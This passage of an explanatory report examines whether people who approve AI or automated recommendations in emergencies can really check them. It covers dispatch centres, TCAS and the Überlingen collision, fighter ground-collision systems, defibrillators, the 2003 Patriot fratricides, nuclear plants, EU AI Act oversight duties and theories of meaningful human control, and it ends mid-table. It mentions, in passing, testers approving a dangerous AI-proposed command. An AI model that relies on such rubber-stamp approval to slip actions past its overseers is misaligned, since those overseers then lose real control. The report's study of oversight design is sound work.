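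Missing information may do as much harm as a short deadline. The trauma clinicians had only seconds but had just heard a full report, and they resisted wrong advice better than the face-matching volunteers, who had unlimited time but could no longer see the faces. This comparison is only suggestive, because the two groups also differ in expertise and much else. It fits the fireground studies, in which commanders who already understood the situation could judge an action in under a minute.

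Severe time pressure can also make approval a rubber stamp by itself. If a dispatcher has three seconds to answer a message that takes ten to read, her approval can't depend on its content, however skilled she is and however few requests she gets. When there is enough time to read the message, the experiments suggest that time pressure has a gradual effect, which varies with the order of the steps and the information available.

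Fewer studies have examined what people risk by refusing a recommendation. Some of the trauma clinicians worried that going against the AI would make colleagues distrust them or expose them to legal action. One surgical resident expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, without knowing how accurate it was. A short deadline would make this problem worse if refusing requires a written reason and accepting takes only a click.

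Holding people responsible for what they approve may not prevent this. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had professional pilots fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed, and telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Afterwards, pilots also tended to "remember" cues that would have justified their decisions but had never appeared. A dispatcher who sincerely says that she checked the patient's breathing before approving may be mistaken in the same way, so the recording of the call is better evidence than her account.

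## How do aircraft, defibrillators and missile defences divide the last seconds between person and machine?

Pilots, missile crews and reactor operators can face emergencies that leave less time than a 911 call. The engineers who built their equipment found different ways to divide tasks between person and machine in those last seconds or minutes.

| System | Time available | Who acts | Who can stop it | Record |
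|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS (airliners about to collide) | 15 to 35 seconds | The pilot, on the machine's instruction; on some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot | The pilot, though the rules rarely allow it | 71 deaths in 2002 after one crew followed a controller instead |
| Auto GCAS (fighters about to hit the ground) | The last moment at which pulling up still works | The machine | The pilot | 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved, by the manufacturer's count |
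| Defibrillators | Minutes, with survival falling throughout | A person presses the button, or nobody does on fully automatic models | The person, by not pressing | Full automation was no less safe in tests on manikins |
| Patriot missile batteries | About a minute in one 2003 case | The crew or, in automatic mode, the machine | The crew | Nine enemy missiles engaged and two friendly aircraft shot down in 2003 |
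| Nuclear plants | Often the first 30 minutes of an accident | The machine | Operators, in some designs | Operators cut off cooling that had started automatically at Three Mile Island |

### Airliners: the machine instructs and the pilot flies

The traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) works independently of air traffic control. About once a second it signals nearby aircraft, whose replies reveal their distance and altitude, and calculates whether any is on a collision course. The *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, describes two stages. A voice first calls "traffic, traffic", typically 20 to 48 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest. If the danger remains, the system issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb, climb", 15 to 35 seconds before that point. When both aircraft carry TCAS, the units coordinate so that one crew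 hears "climb" and the other "descend".

The pilot should begin the manoeuvre within five seconds of the warning. Suppose an aircraft in level flight gets the shortest typical warning, 15 seconds, and has to climb at the usual 1,500 feet a minute. It takes about three seconds to reach that rate at the standard acceleration. A pilot who starts after five seconds gains about 210 feet before the aircraft pass, while one who starts after ten gains about 85.

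EUROCONTROL tells pilots not to judge whether an advisory is necessary, because they can't know that at the time. Even a pilot who can see another aircraft may be looking at the wrong one. So TCAS has no approval step. Following every advisory without judging it is part of the pilot's job as regulators define it, although a dispatcher who treated recommendations that way would be rubber-stamping them.

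### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The rules were less clear when a Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo plane with two pilots approached each other at night over southern Germany. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing |
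|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "traffic, traffic" |
| 21:34:49 | The controller orders a descent | |
| 21:34:56 | The crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" | TCAS: "descend, descend"; the captain starts down about two seconds later |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the order | |
| 21:35:10 | | TCAS: "increase descent" |
| 21:35:19 | | The crew reports a TCAS descent, which the controller doesn't hear |
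| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "increase climb" | |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide | The aircraft collide |

All 71 people died in the collision. The controller's order reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the TCAS advisory that contradicted it, and the investigators believe the crew would have followed TCAS if he had not spoken first. A copilot who had no duties on that flight pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down." The copilot mentioned the advisory again eight seconds before the collision, but the descent continued. The crew's behaviour resembles that of hurried people in some of the experiments on AI advice, who stayed close to the first answer they had.

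The captain had reason to trust the controller, who had described the conflicting traffic and seemed to be in control. But the controller was alone, working at two desks on two radio frequencies, and had spent minutes trying to phone an airport over a faulty line. He didn't know that TCAS had issued any advisories. He told the Tupolev's crew the other aircraft was ahead to the right, when it was on their left. A controller in Karlsruhe had seen the conflict more than two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich by phone.

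ICAO (2002), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, pointed out in a letter to governments that its 1997 training objectives already called for pilots to follow the advisory if a controller contradicted it. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but also described air traffic control as the basic protection against collisions and TCAS as a help when there was no contact with a controller. The crew had taken TCAS courses but had never practised in a simulator, because the Russian simulators lacked the equipment. BFU blamed both the contradictory rules and the crew's decision, and three months after the accident it asked ICAO to make following an advisory compulsory.

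The British version of the rule, UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, now requires pilots to follow the advisory "even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction, and forbids them to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. The only exception is when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. ICAO gives warnings of a stall or of the ground ahead priority over TCAS. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller may not try to change the aircraft's path.

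TCAS gets priority because it has better information than the controller about the risk of collision. It updates every second, whereas a controller's radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds, and only TCAS has coordinated the manoeuvre with the other aircraft. A pilot who follows the controller instead may fly into the path of a crew following TCAS. This nearly caused another collision when the pilot of a Boeing 767 ignored a "descend" advisory and climbed on a controller's instruction, while an Airbus A319 was climbing as its own TCAS required. According to Learmount, an aviation journalist, the aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

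### How often do pilots follow the instruction?

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) used a year of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace to check what aircraft did after an advisory. It counted a pilot as following the advisory if, after eight seconds, the aircraft was changing its climb or descent about as fast as one could reasonably expect.

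| Response after 8 seconds | All advisories (894) | "Climb" (148) | "Descend" (122) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 55% | 30% | 34% |
| Right direction but too weak | 31% | 41% | 35% |
| No response | 9% | 24% | 23% |
| Opposite direction | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Excessive | 4% | 3% | 4% |

Most of the other advisories told pilots to level off, and pilots did so correctly about two-thirds of the time. They did worst when they were in level flight and had to start climbing or descending. Pilots followed the advisory in 2 of 38 such aircraft and did not respond in 24.

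More time didn't help much. Thirty-five pilots had not responded to a "climb" advisory after eight seconds. Four seconds later, 13 of the advisories had ended. Of the other 22 pilots, 20 were still not responding and 2 were moving in the wrong direction. These pilots don't seem to have been still deciding what to do.

The timings are rough because the radar data refreshed only every four seconds, and the researchers did not investigate why pilots responded as they did. Older American figures showed somewhat higher compliance. The business aviation trade association NBAA (2012) quoted an estimate that pilots complied with 65 to 70 percent of advisories that required a manoeuvre. US guidance at the time let pilots disregard an advisory if they had definitely seen the other aircraft, so some of the non-compliance may have been within the rules.

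Alarm fatigue of the kind seen in hospitals is an unlikely explanation. The European recordings covered more than nine million flight hours and contained 1,256 first advisories, about one every 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would get one roughly every ten years, which is too rare to cause fatigue but also too rare for the pilot to learn from experience how useful advisories are.

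Pilots have reason to think that many advisories are needless. TCAS has no information about the height at which an aircraft will level off, so when one is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another, the system may predict a collision. Most advisories occur within 2,000 feet of such a levelling-off. A pilot who knows the planned level may well be right that the aircraft would not have collided, but EUROCONTROL warns that only a later analysis of the recordings can establish this.

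Ignoring an advisory can be dangerous when aircraft are close. In close encounters after a "descend" advisory, Michalski and Drozdowski found an average vertical gap of 407 feet when pilots followed it, 295 feet when they didn't follow it fully and 60 feet when they went the opposite way. Those averages come from only 4, 12 and 2 aircraft, judged by a stricter scoring method, so they suggest that following the advisory widens the gap but are not a reliable measure of how much.

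### When the autopilot flies the manoeuvre

Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023) traces the company's remedy to the Überlingen collision. On suitably equipped aircraft, the autopilot can now fly the TCAS advisory itself. It starts within three to five seconds and aims for a climb or descent rate just inside the range that TCAS requires. The pilot watches, and can disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand at any time.

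In *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, Airbus reports on more than 130,000 flights by its A350 and A380 aircraft, all of which have this function. Crews left the autopilot on to fly the manoeuvre in 91 percent of advisories. Airbus sells the system, and the figure doesn't measure how well crews flew by hand in the other 9 percent. Still, the contrast with the radar study is large. The most likely reason is that a busy or doubtful pilot who does nothing in an A350 complies with the advisory, whereas doing nothing in an older aircraft means ignoring it.

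The function is spreading slowly. Airbus has fitted it to new A330s since 2012 and new A320-family aircraft since 2017, but in 2021 only about a third of those in service had it switched on. Airbus also offers software that slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned height, after a TCAS "traffic" alert. This prevents many of the advisories that pilots consider needless, so the remaining ones deserve more attention.

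### Fighters: the machine waits until the pilot has run out of time

Auto GCAS, the automatic ground collision avoidance system, keeps pilots from flying an undamaged fighter into the ground. They may have lost track of which way is up, been concentrating on a target, or fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes caused 75 percent of pilot deaths in the F-16, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the US Air Force and NASA.

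An automatic system on the F-16 continuously compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It needs no action from the pilot, who may be unconscious, but a conscious pilot can override it. When a student pilot fainted during training in Arizona, his F-16 dived towards the ground. The system had begun the recovery by the time he woke up and pulled up harder himself.

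The designers' main difficulty was deciding when the system should take over. A fighter diving at 200 metres a second is still a kilometre from the ground five seconds before impact, and a pilot on an attack run may intend to be there. A system that took over that early would repeatedly interrupt sound flying, and pilots would switch it off. The U.S. Air Force therefore requires the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision with the ground. By then a competent pilot would already have pulled up, so the system hardly ever overrides a pilot who is in control.

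In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2016) found that test pilots' trust in the system depended on the near absence of needless activations, on manoeuvres that resembled what a pilot would have chosen, and on training that let pilots see for themselves that the system worked. Test pilots are an unusual group, but the finding fits the research on hospital alarms.

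Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since it entered service in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably from an earlier date, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 percent of fatal crashes of this type. Both counts may be out of date. In May 2026 the U.S. Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system on its F-16s (*Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*, 2026). Both counts also come from the system's developers, with no matching count of needless activations. But when a fighter with an unconscious pilot is about to hit the ground, what would have happened without the system is clearer than in most safety statistics.

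### Defibrillators: what is the button for?

An automated external defibrillator, the kind found on walls in stations and offices, divides the work differently. A bystander sticks two pads on the patient's chest, and the machine analyses the heart's electrical signal to determine whether a shock could help. If so, a semi-automatic model charges and tells the bystander to press a button. A fully automatic model warns everyone to stand clear and delivers the shock itself.

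A defibrillator's shock button lets the bystander make sure nobody is touching the patient before the shock, which she can see and the machine can't reliably detect. This is the one thing she can judge better than the machine. Although the button looks like a way to approve a medical decision, she usually can't read a heart rhythm and has no way to question the machine's analysis. She also can't give a shock that the machine considers wrong, because the button works only after the machine has advised one.

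This division is reasonable because the machine's part is narrow and experts have measured its accuracy. Under the American Heart Association's 1997 performance goals, the software should detect more than 90 percent of coarse ventricular fibrillation, the typical rhythm that needs a shock, and withhold the shock in more than 99 percent of normal rhythms. Manufacturers can test the software against these goals using recordings that cardiologists have already classified.

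The limited evidence doesn't support the idea that a human check before a defibrillator's shock makes it safer. The European Resuscitation Council's 2010 guidelines cite an experiment with a manikin in which untrained nursing students made fewer safety errors with a fully automatic defibrillator than with a semi-automatic one. In a second simulation, untrained members of the public were no less safe with the fully automatic model. One plausible reason is that users of a semi-automatic model stay close to the patient because they have to find and press a button, while users of a fully automatic one have nothing left to do and can step back.

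The guidelines also noted the lack of data from real patients. Tests on manikins can't measure how often a frightened relative would grab the patient's hand at the wrong moment.

Full automation can't save much time when the rescuer presses the button promptly. By the estimates for delayed CPR, a five-second hesitation lowers the chance of survival by less than 1 percent. Automation would help more when a rescuer freezes or doesn't understand the prompt, and never presses the button. The number of such rescuers matters more for the choice between the two models than the average speed of those who press.

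### Patriot batteries in 2003: a veto that didn't work

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires at those it identifies as threats. Its crew can choose a mode in which they must order each launch, or an automatic mode with a veto window, in which the battery fires unless they stop it. The automatic mode is meant for when many missiles arrive at once and a crew could not approve each launch in time.

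During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's computer had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the aircraft appeared to be flying straight at the battery. It did not answer the electronic challenge that identifies friendly aircraft. The battery's operators had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

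The British inquiry concluded that if the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. It also found that their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general rather than on spotting false alarms. The battery had no voice or data link to its headquarters because the equipment was still on its way from the US, so nobody with a wider view of the sky could correct the crew.

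Ten days later, another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that the system was showing a missile that didn't exist. An officer ordered the operators to make the launchers ready but not to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The operators could in principle still have vetoed the launch, but they didn't realise they needed to.

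In findings published in 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged the Patriot a success against missiles because its batteries had engaged all nine that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found that their largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, not the war that took place. The Army had trained operators to trust the software. Electronic identification of friendly aircraft worked poorly, and the batteries couldn't easily share what they detected with other units. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new displays, software and training.

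Trust in the system was misplaced partly because missiles were so rare compared with aircraft. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the 30 days of major combat, more than 4,500 for each of the nine missiles. If the system had wrongly classified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. Only around 69 percent of its missile classifications would then have been correct, a measure known as positive predictive value. The true risk per flight is harder to calculate, because some 60 batteries were watching and several could see the same aircraft. An operator who had learned in training that the software was nearly always right would not have expected such a large share of false targets.

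### Nuclear plants: no credit for quick operators

Designers of nuclear plants avoid depending on fast human decisions. When engineers show that a plant can survive an accident such as a broken cooling pipe, they have to assume that the operators do nothing useful for a stated time, during which automatic systems must keep the reactor safe. Germany and Britain generally use 30 minutes, and other countries have used shorter periods. An American standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, varies the time with the type of accident and adds more for each control that an operator has to work.

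The rule allows half an hour, although an operator can press a button within seconds, because the operator must first work out what has happened while hundreds of indicators are changing at once. Operators may act sooner, but the designer can't count on them doing so.

Designers must also decide whether operators should be able to interfere with an automatic system. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps started automatically after about two minutes. Within minutes, the operators cut back the flow because an instrument seemed to show too much water in the system, and about half of the reactor's core melted. Britain's nuclear regulator now expects designs in which staff can start a safety system themselves but can't cancel it when it is acting correctly. This protects against operators mistakenly overriding the system, but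 it relies on the designers having foreseen when the action is correct.

### What carries over to emergency services

Fire agencies could fairly easily borrow the TCAS rule on conflicting orders. A fire crew whose app and supervisor disagree about retreating has the same problem as the Tupolev's crew, and an agency can decide beforehand which instruction prevails. But it shouldn't automatically give the app priority. TCAS has priority because it has better information than the controller on a single question, and few fire apps have that advantage over a supervisor. An agency might decide that whichever instruction tells the crew to retreat prevails, since an unnecessary retreat usually does less harm than a late one.

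A call centre could also copy the division of work between a defibrillator and its user. The screen could prompt the dispatcher to report whether she has heard the patient breathing normally, instead of prompting her to accept or refuse "probable cardiac arrest". Her answer would supply a fact that the software may have missed.

The timing of Auto GCAS is harder to transfer to emergency response. A fighter is undamaged until it hits the ground, so the machine can wait until the last moment without making the outcome worse. But a patient in cardiac arrest loses some chance of survival every second, so software that waited until the dispatcher had clearly missed the arrest would always act late. Waiting suits emergencies with a sharp deadline, such as a road that will flood at a known water level.

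Planners could apply the nuclear rule to almost any emergency by asking what would happen if nobody approved anything for the first 30 minutes. In Kerr County, a plan that met this rule would have needed a way to warn the camps without relying on the overloaded dispatchers, such as a siren triggered by a river gauge.

Most of these machines solve narrow problems that engineers can measure, which is the largest obstacle to applying their designs to emergency calls. The height of a hill is in a database, and a cardiologist can label a heart rhythm. The machines also choose between few actions, such as climbing or descending, or shocking or not shocking. ShakeAlert is similar because it detects one kind of event and sends one kind of message. Software that listens to emergency calls has to work from what a frightened person says about somebody else's symptoms, and the service may never learn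 whether the recommendation was right. An agency can't set a last safe moment, or justify taking away the dispatcher's veto, without knowing how often the software is wrong and on which calls.

The Patriot's task was the most like a dispatcher's. It had to use incomplete signals to pick out a few dangerous cases among thousands of harmless ones, and a mistake could kill. Prompts to send callers to a nurse line involve a similar judgement, except that the rare dangerous cases are the callers who must not be diverted. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute, a working veto and full training, but nearly everything they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had misclassified it. A dispatcher has the advantage of being able to ask the caller another question.

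## What do law and theories of human control ask of the person who approves?

The European Union's AI Act treats software that evaluates emergency calls as high-risk and requires that people be able to oversee it, but sets no minimum time for a decision. Philosophers who have tried to define human control attach less importance to the moment of approval than the law does. Critics of oversight rules doubt that the people who approve AI recommendations can do what the rules require.

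### Which emergency systems the AI Act covers

The AI Act lists high-risk uses of AI in an annex and permits them only if the AI meets extra requirements. Point 5(d), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, covers AI "intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls by natural persons". It also covers AI that triages emergency patients, and AI that dispatches police, firefighters, ambulances and other first response services or prioritises their calls.

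The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples.

| System | Status in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant that listens to a call for signs of a life-threatening emergency | High-risk | It helps classify the call |
| Software that flags urgent calls in a queue while a person decides the order | High-risk | It separates life-threatening calls from the rest |
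| Wildfire system that recommends where to send staff | High-risk | Its purpose is to decide when or where services go |
| Analysis of flood or wildfire risk before a probable emergency, which analysts and a commander confirm | Exempt | It only prepares a decision |
| Display that shows a commander where casualties are | Exempt | It presents facts without ranking patients |
| Transcription that picks out keywords | Not covered | It doesn't evaluate the call |

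The first example closely resembles the Copenhagen alert. Seattle's nurse line prompts would probably belong with it if a European service used them.

Under the draft, a company can't exempt a system from the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement", such as an "accept" button, because a person's presence doesn't change what the system is for. However, the exemption for risk analysis relies partly on people confirming the result. That is reasonable when analysts have hours before a flood, but if a company claimed the same exemption for a tool used when people have only a minute to decide, they might confirm the result without checking it.

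Excluding standalone transcription from the high-risk category leaves a gap, because a wrong transcript can mislead a dispatcher as badly as a wrong recommendation. But if the transcript feeds software that classifies the call, the Commission would treat the two as one high-risk system. It is less clear whether point 5(d) covers AI that recommends evacuating a zone, because that point is about sending emergency services, not telling residents to leave.

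None of these examples binds a court. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, and there is no formal timetable for adopting it, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* (2026), a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final version will be advisory, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 contains the duty of human oversight, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the wording as of July 2026. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must supply it in such a way that the people overseeing it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

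- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system at all;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A dispatcher with a "refuse" button can override a recommendation immediately. Knowing when to do so is harder, and she has to learn most of that before the call. If a centre uses AI to answer calls when every dispatcher is busy, as New Orleans does for some crash calls, it can safely use the stop button only when somebody is free to answer, because callers would otherwise be left waiting.

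Article 14 requires oversight to be effective and to suit the risks and the context, but it doesn't specify how long the person must have or what share of wrong recommendations she should catch. A regulator could argue that a three-second gate for a ten-second message fails this requirement, but nobody can test that argument until the duty applies in late 2027.

Lawmakers required a stronger check for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. Lawmakers set no such rule for emergency calls, where waiting for a second person's confirmation would often use up the available time.

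The AI Act's clause on awareness of automation bias is weak because a dispatcher can know about the bias and still give in to it. Telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference, and there is little reason to expect a warning about bias to do more. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. It also finds the awareness requirement hard to enforce.

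The dispatch centre controls much of that context because it decides how many people are on shift and how many calls each one handles. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, such users of AI must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. That support could reasonably include enough colleagues to leave time for checking, but the article doesn't specify this.

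### When the European duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) made the delay law in July 2026. For the uses in Annex III, including emergency calls, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Software that also counts as a medical device may instead come under the rules for regulated products, which start on 2 August 2028.

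If a system is already on the market before the duties' start date, they apply only once its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public ambulance service that installs call-sorting software in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before Article 14 applies.

One reason for the delay was that technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one standard, on quality management for providers, and are still developing the rest. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on applying Article 14, which could include more detail about time.

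Organisations already had to ensure that staff understood AI well enough, but the amendment weakened this to a duty to take measures to support that understanding. In *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) expects that emergency services will have to review some of their practices.

### Rules in the United States

The US has no close federal counterpart to point 5(d). Cities, counties and states run most 911 centres, while the main federal rules on overseeing AI apply only to federal agencies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Agencies had a year to comply. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's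 rights or safety, and as in Europe, it still counts as high-impact when a person oversees it. The memorandum could therefore cover a tool at the US Wildland Fire Service but not the prompts at Seattle's fire department.

Other federal documents are advisory. The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the standards agency NIST, recommends that organisations define and assess their human oversight. The papers by NTIA and CISA on AI in 911 centres impose no duties either. Local law can be stricter, which is why critics in Seattle wanted the city to review its AI under the surveillance ordinance.

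Many US states protect 911 centres and their staff from lawsuits over ordinary negligence, though usually not over gross negligence. This spares a dispatcher from paying damages for an honest mistake made in seconds, but it also gives her employer less reason to fear a lawsuit over a badly designed approval step.

Professional standards are closer to a dispatcher's daily work. The American Heart Association recommends that centres meet its time targets and review recordings of cardiac arrest calls. A centre that followed this advice would already have some of the evidence it needs to tell whether its dispatchers catch the software's mistakes.

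### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" spread through debates about autonomous weapons, where people often used it without defining it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a definition in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that is her own and that responds to reasons. From this they derived two conditions:

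- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also recognises that others can rightly hold them responsible for it.

In a dispatch centre, "the system" includes the software, the dispatcher and the centre's rules. Suppose the software recommends sending a caller with stomach pain to a non-urgent line, and the dispatcher has 20 seconds to respond. Reading a 24-word prompt takes her about six seconds and clicking takes perhaps two, so she has 12 left, enough for one short question and an answer.

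One way to check tracking is to change the facts and see whether the outcome changes. Suppose the caller mentioned earlier that the pain is spreading to his arm, which can be a sign of a heart attack. If the software missed this but the dispatcher heard it, she refuses the recommendation, and the system as a whole has responded to the right reason. If he hasn't mentioned it, she will find out only if her one question is about that. In a 20-second approval, she can therefore respond to reasons she already has, but not to many new ones.

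The approver's reasons also have to be relevant. A dispatcher who accepts a recommendation because ten callers are waiting is responding to a real fact, but the service may not want that fact to decide whether this patient gets an ambulance. The service has to settle this in advance, because a dispatcher with 12 seconds to decide can't work out a policy on scarce ambulances.

A system can pass the tracking test even if the dispatcher approves every recommendation without checking it, provided the software responds to the relevant facts by itself. A fully automatic defibrillator does roughly this for heart rhythms. A system with a conscientious dispatcher can still fail if neither she nor the software can find out the relevant facts.

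Tracing depends much less on the 20 seconds, because the dispatcher would need to have learned before the call how often the software is wrong about stomach pain. Under the theory, the person who understands the system could instead be a medical director who studied the software's errors, chose to use it and accepts responsibility for the results.

In practice, the knowledge may be scattered. The vendor knows the software, the director knows how many ambulances there are, and the dispatcher knows what the caller said. Unless someone follows up with the callers, nobody understands the system's effects. Seattle stopped tracking how long ambulances take when the nurse line orders them, which makes tracing harder even though a dispatcher approves every transfer.

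The two conditions are more useful for identifying where control is missing than for measuring it. They don't specify how many relevant reasons a system must respond to, and people can disagree about which reasons are relevant. For example, a caller wants the best care for himself, but the emergency service must also consider the next caller.

### Responsibility without control

A person who approves an AI recommendation may be blamed for a failure even if they had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

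One of Elish's cases is Three Mile Island, where operators cut back the emergency cooling. A control-room light showed only that the stuck valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was closed. Human error is only part of the explanation, because the light did not show the valve's actual position.

An approval gate produces evidence for that kind of blame. The log records that a named dispatcher accepted the recommendation at 14:32:07, but probably not that the prompt omitted the caller's chest pain or that she had handled 80 calls that day. The record makes her formally answerable, but it does not meet the tracing condition unless she also understood the system.

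Elish's cases show how blame can shift but not how often it does, and people other than the operator are sometimes held responsible too. In 2007, after the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four managers of the air traffic control company who were responsible for the controller's working conditions.

### Rules that ask for what people can't do

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and questioned whether they work at all. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight the policies require, and that the promise of a human check makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms and then blame frontline staff for the errors.

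Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm and to provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the German economic institute ZEW, expresses a similar worry in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*: "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea."

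The experiments partly support Green's first objection. The Swedish dispatchers would have scored higher if they had followed every recommendation, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. But the trauma clinicians rarely abandoned their own answer for a wrong recommendation, even with seconds left. What people can do at a gate depends so much on their knowledge of the case that it is too strong to claim that oversight fails in general. This variation is also a good reason to accept Green's proposal and demand evidence for each gate.

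The second objection applies less to the AI Act than to a rule that relies on human approval alone, because the Act also sets accuracy and risk management requirements for high-risk systems. But a service could follow Article 14 by giving dispatchers training, a warning about automation bias and a "refuse" button without measuring whether they refuse the right recommendations.

### What a person can add

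The main practical argument for keeping a person in the decision is that she may know something the software doesn't. A dispatcher can hear that a caller is whispering because someone else is in the room, or remember that the bridge on the ambulance's route closed this morning. The argument is convincing only when she has a source of information other than the software's summary.

A second argument is that an evacuation order can force people out of their homes, and they can reasonably expect an official to explain it and face the consequences. But an official can be accountable without approving each order as it goes out. A sheriff who agreed in May that zone 4 would evacuate if a fire crossed the ridge can explain that decision in August, perhaps better than a sheriff who was woken by a phone call at 3 a.m. to make it.

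People can also refuse actions that are unlawful or absurd. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the report. He judged it a false alarm, partly for a reason that didn't come from the system: a real attack would hardly begin with five missiles. He was right, as the satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches.

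Counting on every operator to do the same would be rash. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also saw a false threat on the screen, and they fired. A human approver will stop some absurd actions, which may justify requiring approval if the action is catastrophic, but a service that relies on this should test whether its approvers do so.

### Control before and after the call

If a person approving a recommendation has so little control in 20 seconds, most of the control has to come from elsewhere. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory allows for this, because designers and managers can also supply the reasons a system responds to. Designers and managers can spend months deciding which callers the software may never divert and how many false alerts are acceptable. An agency administrator similarly sets limits in advance when she delegates authority to an incident commander.

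Monitoring can also reveal errors that no individual dispatcher would notice. Suppose 1 in 200 of the transfers the software recommends is wrong. A dispatcher who transfers 300 callers a year will send one or two the wrong way and may never hear about it. A centre with 20 such dispatchers will have about 30 wrong transfers, enough to show, for instance, that many involve callers with a particular accent. The centre can then change the software for everyone.

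Design can exclude only the mistakes that designers foresee. Hawaii's agency hadn't foreseen sending a false alert, so it had no way to correct one quickly. Monitoring catches the mistakes that designers missed, but only after some callers have been harmed, and only if the service finds out what happened to them. When a mistake is both new and serious, the dispatcher may be the only person who can prevent the first harm, so it is worth giving her enough time and information to try.

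## Which designs leave a person a real decision in the time available?

Even when a recommendation is right, the patient or resident has to wait while somebody confirms it. An emergency service can estimate whether the wait is worthwhile by comparing a system that requires approval with one that lets every recommendation take effect immediately.

### When is waiting worth it?

The comparison needs seven quantities. The values below are invented for illustration. Harm can be measured in any unit, as long as the unit stays the same.

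| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a recommendation is wrong | 0.05 |
| c | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer stops | 0.5 |
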